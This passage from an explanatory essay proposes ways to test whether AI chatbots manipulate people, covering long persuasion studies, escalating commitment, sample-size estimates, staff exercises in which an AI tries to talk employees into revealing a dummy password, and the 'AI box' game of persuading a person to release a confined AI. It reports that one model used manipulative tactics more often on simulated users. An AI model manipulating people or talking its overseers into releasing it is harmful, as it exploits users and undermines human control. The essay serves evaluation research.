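Recruiting people for a violent group would presumably qualify. But a healthy, well-paid chemist has none of the listed vulnerabilities, so a case about him would have to prove that the technique was manipulative, which is hard if the AI told him only well-chosen facts. A fine would also do little to deter a violent movement running its own copy of an open-weight model. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests should examine the process of manipulation as well as its results, because developers can observe what a model does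 before release but usually can't observe the harm.

### Better tests

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used only text and left out groups, companionship and romance. A better study would include some of these.

A useful test of manipulation by AI would last for weeks. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot with a harmless goal, such as interesting them in a local conservation group, or to one without a goal. After a month, the researchers would stop paying the volunteers to chat and count how many carried on. This would measure whether people keep coming back, which the Unification Church depended on. Measuring the volunteers' opinions every week would show whether each conversation shifts them as much as the last.

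The study would also ask participants for a substantial sacrifice, such as giving unpaid Saturdays to the conservation group instead of part of a bonus. If the chatbot built up to this gradually with half of them and asked the other half for everything at once, the study would test escalating commitment over a realistic period.

Testing whether skilled people are harder to persuade is more difficult, because measuring a difference between two groups takes far more participants than measuring an average. Suppose changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 25 points across people. A study would need about 8,700 participants, half of them engineers, to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI moves engineers 3 points less than it moves other people. It would need about 800 to detect a difference of 10 points. Studies of specialists can therefore rule out strong immunity to persuasion,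 but not small differences in susceptibility.

For people with rare access, an exercise would be more informative than a survey. Many companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails. With the staff's agreement, a company could also let an AI spend several weeks trying to talk them into a harmless breach, such as revealing a dummy password. Barnes mentions an early version of this idea, the "AI box" experiment, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

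Testing group pressure requires a chat room in which participants know that some members may be AI, but not which ones. Researchers could vary how many accounts agree and whether one dissents, as Asch did. In any long study, researchers should also ask participants how often they see friends and family, to find out whether the chatbot is weakening those ties.

Researchers can't ethically try to recruit people into a violent group, cut them off from their families, or test a manipulative companion on someone who is psychotic. Akbulut's team had approval from a review board chaired by independent academics, and made every participant pass a quiz on what had really happened in the study. Such limits are right, but they mean that studies exclude the people at greatest risk.

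Several substitutes can fill part of the gap:

- Researchers can test protection instead of harm. They could randomly assign a chatbot to encourage some users to talk things over with a friend, then see whether those users are harder to persuade and see their friends more.
- Companies often give a new feature, such as a longer memory, to some users before others. Comparing the two groups before and after would work like the studies of German radio, with the order of release taking the place of the hills.
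- Users can donate their chat logs. Collecting them from ordinary users as well as from people who came to harm would provide the comparison group that the current logs lack.
- Language models can play the part of users, which is cheap and hurts nobody. But Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, so simulations are better for finding problems than for measuring them.

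Researchers would probably learn the most from the second of these, because it covers millions of real users, including vulnerable ones, and adds no risk beyond what the company was already going to create. But it depends entirely on the companies, which hold the data and have published very little of it.
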